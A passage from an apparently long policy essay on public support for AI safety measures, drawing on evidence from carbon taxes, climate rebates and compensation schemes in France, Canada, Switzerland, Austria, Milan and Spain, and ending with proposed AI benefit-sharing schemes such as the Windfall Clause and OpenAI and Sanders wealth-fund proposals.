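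The off-switch question provides a little evidence against there being a large group of people who want chaos and oppose AI safety. Only 6% of all respondents disagreed with the off switch. If 15% of all respondents wanted chaos, most of that 15% must have agreed with the off switch or been unsure. This evidence is weaker than it looks because people tend to agree with survey statements, and they give up nothing by supporting an off switch.

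### Who speaks for AI safety?

People who distrust both companies and government might still trust a movement independent of them. *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement has failed to win the public over because it comes from a narrow part of society. For years, researchers, executives and policymakers discussed the dangers mostly among themselves. In March 2026, a protest outside Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. In a survey about two years earlier, 17 prominent AI safety experts were asked what the field was doing wrong. Their main complaints were that it was too theoretical and too insular.

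The movement's ties to the industry make matters worse. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, said in that survey that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that the people AI affects most will fight hardest. He thinks AI safety advocates can match the industry's money and influence only by allying with people who care about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. Akshyae Singh, who runs a program for people making videos about AI safety, is concerned about fairness. He grew up in India and doubts that a solution will benefit people who had no voice in it. His concern would remain even if polls showed that everyone liked the solution.

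The commentator Anton Leicht argues against a popular movement. He fears that a campaign about everything people dislike in AI will end up dropping existential risk, and that causes that draw crowds, such as halting data centers, often make poor policy. In his view, the movement's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run campaign could destroy both. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organized groups that take part will shape the legislation.

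A broader movement could also lose support on one side of politics. A reader of the article warned that its strategies might turn AI safety into a left-wing cause. Currently, support for the off switch is similar among Democrats (88%) and Republicans (83%).

There is only weak evidence that a narrow movement puts people off its policies. In the AIMS survey, women supported slowdowns and bans more than men did, and Black Americans supported them more than Asian Americans did, before adjusting for trust and perceived risk. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving people the same warning from different speakers. Narrowness may do more harm to the movement's ability to recruit activists and to judge which dangers to put first.

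One difficulty with Leicht's strategy is that it relies on public respect for experts, some of whom have worked for the leading AI companies, but nearly half of Americans say the people leading AI development do not represent their interests.

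## Why do people reject carbon taxes that would protect them?

No pollster seems to have asked whether people would support an AI safety measure that raised their own bills. Researchers have asked many times about carbon taxes, which tax fuels according to the carbon dioxide they release. Drivers pay the tax the next time they buy fuel, while the benefit of slightly less warming comes decades later and is shared by everyone in the world.

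### The Yellow Vests

France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 at €7 per tonne of carbon dioxide. It reached €44.6 in 2018, and the government planned to raise it to €86.2 by 2022. World oil prices were also rising, and diesel cost 23% more in October 2018 than a year earlier. Fuel taxes were due to add another 6.5 cents a litre in January 2019.

Two residents of Seine-et-Marne, near Paris, started an online petition against fuel prices in May 2018. By mid-November it had close to a million signatures, and on November 17 mass demonstrations began. Protesters blocked roads and fuel depots, wearing the high-visibility vests that French law requires drivers to keep in their cars. The interior ministry counted about 288,000 protesters at the peak, and three-quarters of the public supported them at first.

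Many of the Yellow Vest protesters lived in the countryside or on the edges of towns, had little money to spare and needed a car. In a poll of participants, 36% had voted for the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen in 2017 and 28% for the far-left candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon. They were not necessarily against climate policy, and one of the movement's statements called for fuel taxes on ships and airplanes. They objected that households paid most of the carbon tax while many heavily polluting companies were exempt, and that President Macron's government had just repealed the wealth tax. *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (Douenne and Fabre, 2020) notes that most of the growing revenue went into the general budget and not back to households.

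Rural drivers were also angry that in July 2018 the government had cut the speed limit on country roads from 90 to 80 kilometers an hour, hoping to save 200 lives a year. Opponents saw the lower limit as another tax, collected through fines, and vandals attacked more speed cameras once the protests began.

At the end of 2018 the government abandoned the planned increases and froze the carbon tax. In the autumn of 2026 the protests resumed after fuel prices rose again.

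### A tax that would have paid most people

Many economists thought the government's mistake was keeping the revenue from the tax. If the government divides the revenue equally among all adults, most people gain, because the rich burn more fuel than the poor and so pay more of the tax. In February and March 2019, Douenne and Fabre described such a policy to 3,002 French adults. The carbon tax would rise by €50 per tonne, adding 11 cents to a litre of petrol and 13% to the price of heating gas, and every adult would receive €110 a year.

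Only 10% of respondents approved of the tax, and 70% disapproved. Douenne and Fabre calculated from official data on household spending that 70% of households would gain, but 14% of respondents expected to gain, 22% expected no effect, and 64% expected to lose. Only 19% thought the poorest households would benefit, although those households would gain the most.

Respondents had also reported how they heated their homes and how far they drove, so Douenne and Fabre could estimate whether each household would gain or lose. They told many respondents the estimate for a household like theirs, and said that such estimates were right five times out of six. The table shows how many people then agreed with the estimate.

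| What people expected at first | Agreed when told they would gain | Agreed when told they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| To gain | 79% | 82% |
| No effect | 22% | 45% |
| To lose | 12% | 94% |

People readily accepted bad news about the tax and mostly rejected good news. The 82% who accepted bad news come from a small group, but the true figure is very probably above 65%, still far higher than the 12% who accepted good news. The pattern was much the same for households with such large gains or losses that the estimate was almost certainly right, so it probably isn't mainly due to people knowing something about their own fuel use that the estimate missed.

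Opponents of the tax were less likely than its supporters to correct a mistaken belief. In 2020 Douenne and Fabre took this as strong evidence of motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it suits a view they already hold. The published version, *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), is more cautious and lists distrust and uncertainty as other possible explanations. The explanation matters because distrustful people might accept the tax once the payments arrived, whereas someone who has joined a movement against it has other reasons to keep opposing it.

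Beliefs about a carbon tax affect support for it. People who like a tax may think better of its effects, so Douenne and Fabre needed people whose expectations differed by chance. They offered versions that paid only the poorest 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of adults, and randomly assigned each person to a version with a cutoff near their own income. A person poorer than 65% of the population, for example, was equally likely to see a version that included them or one that left them out. Coming to believe that they would not lose made people about 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax (that is, not to reject it). Believing that the tax would work raised acceptance by about 40 points.

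Douenne and Fabre estimated from these effects that approval could reach 90% if everyone had accurate beliefs. That figure extrapolates from the minority who changed their minds to the majority who did not. Even actually being entitled to money had only a modest effect. Acceptance of the version that paid €550 a year to the poorest 20% was 43% among those who would receive the money and 36% among those who would not, according to Douenne and Fabre's later summary.

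Some of the pessimism was justified. Only 17% thought the tax would be effective at reducing pollution and fighting climate change, yet respondents' guesses about how much drivers would cut back were close to economists' estimates. They may have thought the policy was too small. Douenne and Fabre's figures imply that it would cut France's emissions by 0.8% and the world's by 0.01%.

The timing of the survey probably lowered support as well. Before and after the protests, about half of French people accepted an unspecified increase in the carbon tax.

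### What predicts support in other countries

*Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre et al., 2024) surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries between March 2021 and March 2022. It asked them about a carbon tax with equal payments to everyone, a ban on cars with combustion engines, and a public program of green infrastructure, and measured how much of the variation in support for these policies each of their beliefs could explain.

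Three kinds of belief mattered most. Whether people thought a policy would reduce emissions and pollution explained 24% of the variation, whether they expected their own household to lose explained 15%, and whether they expected poor people to lose explained 8%. Worry about the consequences of climate change explained 4%. Income, education, politics, car use, other personal characteristics and differences between countries together explained only 17%.

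These are correlations, and people may adjust their beliefs about a policy to fit their opinion of it. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between calling a policy fair and supporting it (1 would be a perfect match), so for many people the two answers may express a single attitude. An experiment with short videos gives better evidence of what changes support. A video about the damage from climate change hardly affected support for the three policies. A five-minute video explaining how the policies work, and who would gain and lose, raised support for the carbon tax in every country except Mexico. In Germany, where support had been lowest at 27%, it rose by more than half.

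That result looks more hopeful than the French one. The video explained why poorer households would come out ahead, whereas Douenne and Fabre had only stated that they would. Its viewers were also not watching during a national revolt. But they gave their opinions minutes after watching, before an opponent of the tax could reply.

Other researchers pooled 89 datasets from 51 articles, covering 119,465 people in 33 countries, to compare fifteen possible influences on support for climate taxes and laws. The table gives each influence's average correlation with support.

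| Influence | Correlation with support |
|---|---|
| Belief that the policy is fair | 0.65 |
| Belief that the policy is effective | 0.54 |
| Concern about climate change | 0.48 |
| Perceived risk from climate change | 0.31 |
| Belief that climate change is a serious problem | 0.29 |
| Values such as social justice and care for nature | 0.26 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.23 |
| Trust | 0.23 |
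| Right-wing politics | −0.18 |
| Knowledge about climate change | 0.14 |
| Education | 0.13 |
| Values such as wealth and power | −0.09 |
| Age | −0.07 |
| Income | 0.04 |
| Gender | 0.02 (not significant) |

Fairness to others mattered much more than fairness to oneself. The correlation was 0.73 when researchers asked whether a policy shared its costs and benefits fairly between groups, and 0.17 when they asked whether it was fair "for me". This is consistent with the importance of household losses in the 20-country survey, because a person can expect to lose money and still think the loss is fair.

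The two sources seem to disagree about concern over climate change, which ranks third in the table but explained little in the survey. This is probably because the table treats each influence separately, while Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared people who held similar beliefs about the policies. Worried people may be more likely to think a carbon tax will work, but among people who agree about what the tax would do, more worry makes little difference.

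### Would the money arrive?

Someone who distrusts the government may doubt that a promised payment will come. The sociologist Malcolm Fairbrother has long argued that such distrust explains much of the opposition to carbon taxes. Fairbrother (2016) found in two international datasets that trust strongly predicted support for environmental protection. Umeå University's *Political distrust a major barrier to climate action* describes later research by Fairbrother and two colleagues, which found that three-quarters of Europeans believed in climate change and its dangers but only about a third supported higher taxes on fossil fuels. People in high-trust countries such as Sweden were more open to these taxes.

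*When Will People Pay to Pollute?* (Fairbrother, 2017) provides better evidence, from experiments in Britain, that distrust causes the opposition. People were much more willing to pay environmental taxes if they read that the government would cut other taxes in return, but doubts about politicians' honesty appeared to cancel much of this effect. A promise to spend the revenue on the environment made no difference.

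The French figures show that a little distrust can turn an expected gain into an expected loss. Douenne and Fabre adjusted gains for household size and found an average of €24 a year per adult-equivalent, a measure that counts a couple as 1.5. A couple with that average gain would receive €220 and pay about €184 in higher fuel costs, leaving €36. If they thought the chance of receiving the payment was below 84%, they should expect to lose money. On average, respondents expected to lose €89 per adult-equivalent. This couple would expect the same loss if they thought they had only about a one-in-four chance of receiving the payment. Distrust isn't the only possible explanation, but it could lead people who understood the policy perfectly well to give answers like these.

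Other evidence suggests that trust matters less. In the 20-country survey, trust explained under 2% of the variation in support. *Political trust and climate policy choice* reports a conjoint experiment that found little sign that trust changed how people reacted to a policy's complexity, its time horizon or its cost to the economy. Trust may matter mainly by shaping what people expect from a policy. If distrustful people oppose a carbon tax because they think the payment won't arrive, comparing people with the same expectations will hide most of trust's effect. The conjoint result is harder to explain this way, though a policy's cost to the economy is a different concern from whether a household will receive its promised payment.

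Which institutions people trust also matters. In the pooled studies, support correlated more strongly with trust in the bodies that carry out policy, such as courts and the civil service (0.43), than with trust in parties and governments (0.21). If the same is true of AI, people might accept safety tests more readily from a technical agency than from a minister.

### Who would notice the cost of AI safety?

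A carbon tax raises a price that drivers see every week. The costs of most AI safety measures fall first on a few developers, and households would have trouble noticing the cost of mandatory testing in their bills. This should make such measures more popular than carbon taxes. French respondents in the 2019 survey preferred standards and subsidies to taxes, and Douenne and Fabre suggest that they favor the policies with the least visible costs, even when these are a more expensive way to cut emissions.

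People in other countries also tend to prefer rules to prices. In the high-income countries that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues surveyed, 60% supported banning polluting vehicles from city centers, while 37% supported the carbon tax with equal payments. In European Union countries, a general ban on buying combustion-engine cars was more popular than a €10,000 or €100,000 penalty for buying one, possibly because the rich can pay a penalty and carry on, but a ban applies to everyone. Nearly all the proposed AI safety measures are rules, so the defeat of the French tax is weak evidence that the public would reject them.

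The speed limit is a better warning because it was a rule that cost most people no money, yet it still angered the drivers who met it every day. A safety measure that withdrew an AI model people already relied on for work could have a similar effect. A 60-day wait between models is less likely to, because everyone could keep using the models they have. In the 20-country survey, access to public transport was among the strongest predictors of support for climate policy, which also suggests that people resist most when they have no alternative.

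The evidence on fairness probably applies to AI as well. In the pooled studies, fairness correlated more strongly with support for regulations (0.78) than with support for taxes and other economic policies (0.57). French protesters resented the exemptions for large polluters, and David Sacks has similarly complained about AI rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Someone who shares this complaint might oppose mandatory testing even if they expected to pay nothing for it.

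Distrust of government may reduce support for AI safety measures less than it reduces support for carbon taxes. Under a carbon tax with a rebate, people have to trust the government to return their money. Under an AI testing law, they only have to believe that officials will enforce it, and the law restrains companies that many of them also distrust. This advantage would disappear if an AI safety measure imposed a cost on households and the government promised to pay them back.

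### A danger that nobody has observed

Climate change is gradual, and people can already see some of its effects. In each of the 20 countries, at least about three-quarters of people called it an important problem. A video about its dangers could therefore give most viewers little reason to change their minds about policy. Far fewer people have a settled view of catastrophic risk from AI, and messages about human extinction ranked last when researchers tested which warnings would move Americans to act. Warnings might therefore build more support for AI safety than they did for carbon taxes, at least among people who have not yet thought about the danger.

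But people who accept the danger will still ask whether a safety measure would reduce it, and that is harder to show for AI than for climate change. A government can publish its country's emissions every year. For AI, it can publish how many flaws testers found in models, but not how many catastrophes the testing prevented.

Other countries' actions also matter differently for carbon taxes and AI laws. A French carbon tax covers a tiny share of the world's emissions, but every tonne it prevents helps a little, whatever China does. An American law on frontier AI would bind most of the leading developers, so it could reduce the danger far more than one country's carbon tax reduces warming. But it might achieve very little if a developer elsewhere built the dangerous system. Doubts about China could therefore weaken support for AI safety measures even among people who would pay nothing for them.

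### Few people feared cheap fuel

French drivers wanted cheap fuel, and the carbon tax made it more expensive. Most Americans, by contrast, think AI is advancing too quickly, so a delay immediately gives them something they want. In the earlier inequality, *B* (the value of the AI benefits that a measure delays) may be negative for someone who expects AI to take their job. If it is negative enough to outweigh their share of the other costs, the measure is worth having for them even if it does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Few supporters of carbon taxes would have gained from them without the climate benefits.

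This support depends on what the measure does. Someone who fears for their job gains from a pause, but not from a rule that makes developers publish test results but lets them continue at full speed. Support would also weaken if people came to like what AI gave them. Many of the poorest Americans have never used AI tools and would hardly notice if a new model were delayed, whereas people in rural France could not do without their cars. As more people come to need AI for their work or medical care, a measure that makes it scarcer or more expensive will affect them much as the fuel tax affected those drivers.

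## Did compensation win support for climate policy?

The French respondents who doubted that they would gain from a carbon tax were judging a hypothetical payment. Switzerland, Canada and Austria paid carbon rebates, so people there could compare what they were promised with what they received. Milan and Spain instead compensated the small number of people who stood to lose a great deal from a climate policy.

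### Rebates that many people missed

Switzerland has paid a rebate from its carbon tax since 2008. Every resident, including children, gets the same amount, CHF5.35 a month in 2019, as a discount on health insurance premiums. In December 2019, political scientists surveyed 1,050 Swiss residents and found that 85% did not know about the discount. Only 12% knew that the government returned any of the carbon tax to the public.

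Canada's federal government introduced its carbon tax in April 2019, at Can$20 per tonne, in provinces that had no equivalent policy. It returned each province's revenue to households there, as a credit on one adult's income tax return. The credit depended on household size, not income, and was 10% larger in rural areas. The Parliamentary Budget Office, which checks the government's figures, estimated that 80% of households would receive more than they paid.

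The same political scientists surveyed a panel of Canadians in five provinces five times between February 2019 and May 2020. Of these provinces, only Saskatchewan and Ontario had the federal rebate in the summer of 2019. That summer, after almost everyone had filed a tax return, the researchers asked people whether they had received a climate-related benefit and how large it was.

| Province | Said they had received a rebate | Average guess (Can$) | True average (Can$) |
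|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan | 75% | 268 | 444 |
| Ontario | 55% | 149 | 217 |
| British Columbia | 13% | 63 | 0 |
| Alberta | 11% | 83 | 0 |
| Quebec | not given | 54 | 0 |

In Ontario, most of the error came from people who did not realize they had received a rebate. Those who knew guessed $198 on average, close to the true amount. In Saskatchewan, even those who knew about the rebate guessed only $315.

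Support for carbon pricing hardly changed. In Ontario it ended within 2 points of where it started, and in Saskatchewan it rose by 5 points to 32%. Party loyalty made far more difference than the payment. The Liberals had introduced the tax, and the Conservatives strongly opposed it. At the end of the study, 81% of Liberal supporters in Saskatchewan favored carbon pricing, compared with 13% of Conservative supporters there.

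### Does it help to tell people?

In both countries, the researchers tested whether telling people about the rebate would increase support for the tax. They asked half of the Swiss respondents to fetch their health insurance forms and look for the rebate, then showed them a sample form with the amount highlighted. This raised support for the existing tax by 0.19 points on a four-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It did not make people more willing to accept a higher tax, even one that would add only CHF0.03 to the price of a litre of heating oil. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised both the tax and the rebate.

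In Canada, the researchers showed half of 605 people in Ontario and Saskatchewan a mock tax return with their own household's rebate on it. These people raised their estimates of the rebate but did not become more supportive of the tax. They also became more likely to think the rebate failed to cover what the tax cost them, a change concentrated among Conservatives. The researchers had told them nothing about the cost. Perhaps some people had never thought of the rebate as a sum of money, and when they saw the figure they compared it with an exaggerated idea of what they were paying.

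The Canadian result doesn't rule out a small benefit. The estimated effect was a 0.03-point fall in support, but the margin of error runs from a 0.24-point fall to a 0.17-point rise, so the true effect could be nearly as large as the Swiss one. Both experiments tested the effect of telling people about a rebate, not the effect of the rebate itself, so we don't know how popular either tax would have been if the government had kept the money.

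### The end of the Canadian rebate

Canada later replaced the tax credit with quarterly payments, but many people still didn't recognize them. According to the Globe and Mail's *Carbon pricing needs a makeover*, only one of nine banks followed the government's guideline for labeling the deposit, and another came close. The other seven used labels such as "Canada CAI" and "EFT Credit Canada", which people wouldn't understand unless they already knew about the rebate. An opinion article in Common Dreams also blames the government for doing little to publicize the payments, while opponents talked about the tax without mentioning the rebate.

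Support for carbon pricing in Canada fell from 65% in December 2021 to 46% in October 2023, according to the OECD's *Exploring Opportunities to Increase Canadians’ Awareness and Understanding*. Canadians eligible for the rebate tended to think the tax cost them more than they got back. In March 2024, government researchers began an experiment with about 3,000 people to see whether messages correcting myths about the rebate would help.

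A year later, in March 2025, Mark Carney abolished both the tax and the rebate as his first act as prime minister, according to pmottram in *Eight communications lessons from Canada’s carbon tax failure*. The rate fell to zero on April 1, but large industrial polluters continued to pay a carbon price, according to The Receipt, a Canadian website. The economist Leslie Shiell attributes the decision to a widespread belief that the carbon price was a major cause of the rising cost of living (*What Will We Gain from Axing the Tax?*, 2025).

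Campaigners for the rebate think disinformation caused that belief. In the Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada's *Post-Mortem on the Loss of the Carbon Rebate*, a volunteer who had traveled around rural Ontario describes growing distrust of science and government, even in places that used to vote for climate policies. The post-mortem also criticizes how opponents used the Parliamentary Budget Office's reports. The office found that every income group except the richest fifth gained on average when it counted only what households paid in carbon tax. Fewer groups gained when it added indirect costs, and opponents quoted those figures.

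People who doubted that they gained were therefore sometimes right. *From Rebate to Rate Cut*, by the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, cites Shiell's finding that at least half of households gained in four of the eight provinces with the tax in 2024, which implies that most households in the other four did not. The effects also differed between rich and poor households. The institute concluded that low-income households lost out when the government replaced the rebate with an income tax cut, because people who earn little pay little income tax.

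Five years of rebate payments did not protect the carbon tax when prices rose, and many of the voters who stood to lose the rebate did not know they had it. Calling the rebate a failure would still be too harsh, because inflation was high, the tax had quadrupled to $80 by 2024, and a tax without a rebate might have collapsed sooner.

### Austria kept the tax and dropped the bonus

Austria has taxed carbon in heating and motor fuels since 2022. To offset the cost, it automatically paid every resident a "climate bonus". A speaker in the Austrian Parliament said one year's bonus ranged from €145 to €290, depending on where a person lived. Rural residents got more because they have fewer alternatives to driving. The same speaker cited an analysis by parliament's budget service in which the tax and bonus together raised incomes in the poorest tenth by up to 0.9% and left the typical person in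 the richest tenth no better or worse off.

In 2025 Austria's new three-party coalition abolished the bonus but kept the tax. It needed money, and a government supporter told parliament in June that ending the bonus would save about €2 billion, out of total savings of €6.4 billion that year. Holzegger (2025), a member of parliament for the liberal governing party NEOS, also objected that the payment went to chief executives and other top earners. Another speaker in parliament argued that cutting the bonus was not a retreat from climate policy, since it only compensated people and didn't reduce emissions. There had also been complaints about how the bonus was administered. In December 2023 a critic told parliament that the post office had needed extra security staff, and that officials could not find 285,000 residents of foreign origin who were due a payment.

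The Greens, now in opposition, accused the coalition of keeping the unpopular half of the policy. Tomaselli (2025), a Green member of parliament, pointed out that Vice-Chancellor Andreas Babler had once called carbon pricing "a mass tax without a steering effect", yet his government was now taking away the money that offset it. Another Green speaker in parliament called the change a hidden tax increase and a broken promise to rural commuters. Vienna.at's *Who the Abolition of the Climate Bonus Affects the Most* reports two studies showing that abolishing the bonus without a replacement would hit poorer people hardest. The government planned new compensation from 2026, but only for commuters, according to Vienna.at's *After Climate Bonus End*.

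Holzegger's complaint about chief executives makes sense only if the bonus is a subsidy, because the rich also pay more of the tax. The Greens saw the bonus as a refund. Once a government counts a refund as spending, it becomes an obvious thing to cut when the budget is tight.

Austria's decision to end the bonus also supports the French respondents' expectation that a promised payment would not last. Austrians who had accepted the carbon tax because of the bonus still had to pay the tax after the bonus ended. Nobody seems to have measured whether this made Austrians less willing to trust similar offers.

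### Milan's banned cars

Rebates return a small sum to everyone, but a car ban in Milan imposed large losses on a few people. In July 2018 the city government announced a weekday ban on the most polluting cars in Area B, where 97% of the city's residents live. Owners of the banned cars reported a median loss of €3,750, about 17% of a typical resident's yearly income. The right-wing populist party Lega led the opposition.

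*The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the ban changed how these owners voted in the European Parliament election of May 2019. Milan banned diesel cars in the European emission class Euro 4, but not petrol cars in the same class or any cars in the newer Euro 5 class. The paper measures the gap in Lega voting between diesel and petrol owners in Euro 4, then subtracts the same gap in Euro 5. What remains should be the effect of the ban, rather than of other ways in which people who drive old diesels may differ from everyone else.

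The survey covered 293 owners of the banned diesels and 412 owners of the comparison cars. The ban made owners of the banned cars 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the Lega, in a sample where 24.4% did so overall. The estimate is imprecise and clearly differs from zero only after adjusting for age, gender, education and income. Two checks make it more believable. Owners of diesel Euro 5 cars, which the city had not banned, showed no similar shift compared with owners of even newer cars. Owners of the banned cars also had not been moving toward the Lega before the announcement.

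The owners were as likely as other drivers to support cutting emissions, and more interested in donating to a local clean air group. But they were 36 points more likely to say that protecting the environment was more the responsibility of governments and big firms than of citizens. They seem to have objected to paying for everyone else's cleaner air.

The city offered grants toward a replacement vehicle or public transport. Owners who received one were no more likely to vote for the Lega than drivers whose cars were still legal. This is the most quoted result in favor of compensation, but it is the weakest part of the study. People had to apply, so recipients may already have been better informed or friendlier to the city government. The first round of grants also opened only in April 2019, about a month before the election, and was limited to people on low incomes. The round open to everyone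 came in 2020. Some people counted as compensated in the January 2021 survey must therefore have voted before they received anything, and some before they could apply. Colantone and colleagues acknowledge that the result probably mixes actual with expected compensation and may not be causal.

### Spain's bargain with its coal regions

Spain's Socialist government took office in June 2018 and wanted to close the country's remaining coal mines. It spent six weeks negotiating with unions, mining companies and the governments of the mining regions. In October they agreed to close 28 mines by the end of 2019. Miners over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early. Younger miners would get €10,000, 35 days' pay for each year of service, and retraining. The government also promised money for new businesses and environmental restoration in the mining towns. The package was worth €250 million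 over nine years, or about €149,000 for each of the 1,677 jobs at stake.

A general election followed in April 2019. Three researchers compared the Socialist vote in 108 mining municipalities with the vote in 416 others in the same three provinces, using results from five elections since 2008. The Socialists gained ground almost everywhere in 2019, but their vote share rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities. The gap between the two groups had been steady in earlier elections, which makes it more likely that the agreement caused the larger rise.

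The 1.8-point effect is small, but any gain is surprising because voters usually punish a government when a local employer closes. The Socialists' gains also shrank with distance from the nearest mine.

The gains were not larger in towns where more people worked in the mines, so the payments to miners alone don't explain them. They were larger in Asturias, where 31% of mining workers belonged to a union, than in the other two provinces, where about 20% did. Union officials had held local meetings to explain the deal, and the researchers think these meetings persuaded people who didn't work in the mines. That is plausible, but the explanation rests on comparing one province with two others, and something else that set Asturias apart in 2019 could have produced the same pattern.

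Spain was also an easy case in some respects. The mines depended on state aid, and European Union rules required uncompetitive mines that received aid to close by the end of 2018. Miners who expected to lose their jobs anyway could see the agreement as a rescue. If the government had shut a profitable industry, even a generous offer might have looked like a bribe. The study also has no comparison group of towns that lost their mines without compensation, so it can't separate the effect of the money from that of being consulted.

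### What people choose in surveys

Rebates look better in survey experiments than they have in Switzerland and Canada. In a German study reported by the science news service idw, more than 73% of participants accepted a carbon price when the policy visibly returned the revenue to citizens, compared with 47.3% when the revenue went into the general budget. MCC's review of such surveys, *Akzeptanz von CO2-Bepreisung steigt bei Rückverteilung der Einnahmen* (2024), concludes that returning the revenue in any form raises support, but that equal payments to everyone still need explaining.

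Other German surveys suggest why. Respondents to an adelphi research survey rated equal payments below other uses of the revenue because they thought the payments did nothing for the climate and would take too much bureaucracy. Kemfert, Kücük and colleagues found that only about half of German adults would support returning 80% of the revenue in equal payments. Most opponents disliked carbon pricing itself, so a payment was unlikely to win them over.

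People in coal regions want a larger share of climate policy revenue to go to displaced workers than the general public does. Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley (2022), in *Creating Climate Coalitions*, surveyed national samples in the United States and India as well as people in each country's coal regions. They asked how the government should divide the revenue from a policy that would raise energy costs among workers who would lose fossil fuel jobs, protection against climate damage, green energy, and equal payments to taxpayers. The American public gave 34% to green energy, 29% to equal payments and 22% to the workers, while people in American coal country gave the workers 35%. In India, people in coal regions also gave workers more than the public did, 32% compared with 26%, but Indians ranked equal payments last.

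When asked to explain their choices, 32% of people in American coal country mentioned their families, schools or local community, compared with 4% of the general public. People in coal country were also more likely than others to prefer help for the whole community over payments to individual workers, which is consistent with Spain's investment in its mining towns. The general public was willing to give the workers more than a fifth of the money, although few of those respondents would have benefited. This suggests that a government can compensate a small group without losing everyone else's support.

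These answers may not predict whether compensation would win votes. Gaikwad and colleagues mostly asked people to divide up revenue that the government had already raised, which shows what kind of compensation they prefer but not whether it would make them accept the policy. Surveys about hypothetical policies also present the cost and the payment together, from a source with no reason to mislead people, whereas real voters hear about them from rival politicians and may not hear about the payment at all. Polls overestimated support for carbon taxes that voters later rejected in Switzerland and Washington state.

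### When does compensation work?

The evidence that compensation wins support is strongest when it goes to identifiable losers. The results from Milan and Spain are consistent with this, as are the coal region surveys. But neither the Milan nor the Spanish study randomly assigned compensation, and the Milan result could disappear if researchers knew when people received their money. Compensating a few people is also cheaper. Spain's package cost about an eighth of what Austria expected to save in a year by ending its bonus.

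The evidence on visibility comes mainly from one study of Switzerland and Canada, which found a small benefit in one country and none in the other. One of its researchers suggested to the Smart Prosperity Institute (2022), a Canadian research group, that governments could mail checks to make rebates more noticeable. Canada's quarterly deposits were a poor test of whether noticeable rebates win support, because the banks' labels obscured what the deposits were for. Austria sent its bonus directly to people but still abolished it.

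No study has tested whether the timing of payments affects support. Spain announced its terms before the mines closed and before the election, which probably helped. But Canadians received their first rebates within months of the new tax, so early payment alone can't be enough to win support.

The evidence on negotiation comes from the Spanish study alone. Union and business representatives told the researchers that they had wanted the mines to close later but respected the minister's honesty about the date. Those interviews are also among the few pieces of evidence from a real policy that a government can build credibility. Austria shows how a government can lose it, because a later coalition was free to cancel what an earlier one had promised.

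Some AI safety measures would impose losses on people as easy to identify as Spain's miners. If a pause halted the construction of a data center, a government could negotiate with the builders' union and the town that expected the tax revenue. It could also pay small developers' testing fees. But it could not compensate patients who die while a delay holds up a cure, because nobody can identify them in advance and payment after their deaths would come too late to help them.

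## What benefit-sharing schemes have been proposed, and what would they pay?

Benefit-sharing means any arrangement that passes part of AI's economic gains to people who own no part of the AI industry. Unlike a carbon tax, which can fund its own rebate, mandatory testing or a pause raises no money, so a government that wanted to compensate people for such a measure would need another source, most obviously the AI industry. Companies, legislators and academics have proposed several benefit-sharing schemes, but none was in force in December 2026.

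### A promise about extreme profits

The oldest of these proposals is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors published in 2020. An AI company would sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they exceeded a set share of the world's output, a threshold that ordinary commercial success would not reach. The money would go to humanity in general, not to the citizens of one country. A company might sign because the promise costs little while such profits remain unlikely, and it earns goodwill from staff, governments and the public. The promise would be far harder to obtain once the profits arrived.

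In an invented example, a company promises to share 20% of any yearly profit above $1.2 trillion, which is roughly 1% of world output. If it made $2 trillion, it would owe $160 billion, or about $20 for each person on Earth. No company has ever come close to that threshold, and until one did, the promise would pay nothing, however many people lost their jobs to AI. It would also bind only the companies that chose to make it.

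### OpenAI's fund and the 5% offer

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in an April 2026 paper, which its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents as a set of ideas to start a conversation. According to Financial News (2026), a company would start the fund by donating some of its shares to the government, and the fund could then invest in a range of long-term assets and pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper did not commit OpenAI to any of this, but it did promise support for outside work on its ideas. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects.

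A more definite offer emerged in July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* summarizes a Financial Times report that Sam Altman suggested every leading American developer give 5% of its shares to a public fund. The fund would be modeled on Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary. The shares might go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. A deal would probably need an act of Congress, and Congress has not passed one.

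A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation investors gave the company in March, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). Divided among about 133 million American households, that is a one-time payment of $320 each. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value every year, each household would get about $13 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have to be worth about $66 trillion, nearly 80 times its March valuation, for the same stake to pay each household $1,000 a year.

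Even if OpenAI's value rose fivefold, the household payment would rise only to about $64. Shares can gain nearly that much within a year. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and the shares had gained nearly 400% by July 2026.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a compulsory stake ten times as large. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Each company would have to issue enough new shares to give the Treasury 50% of the company. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the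 company.

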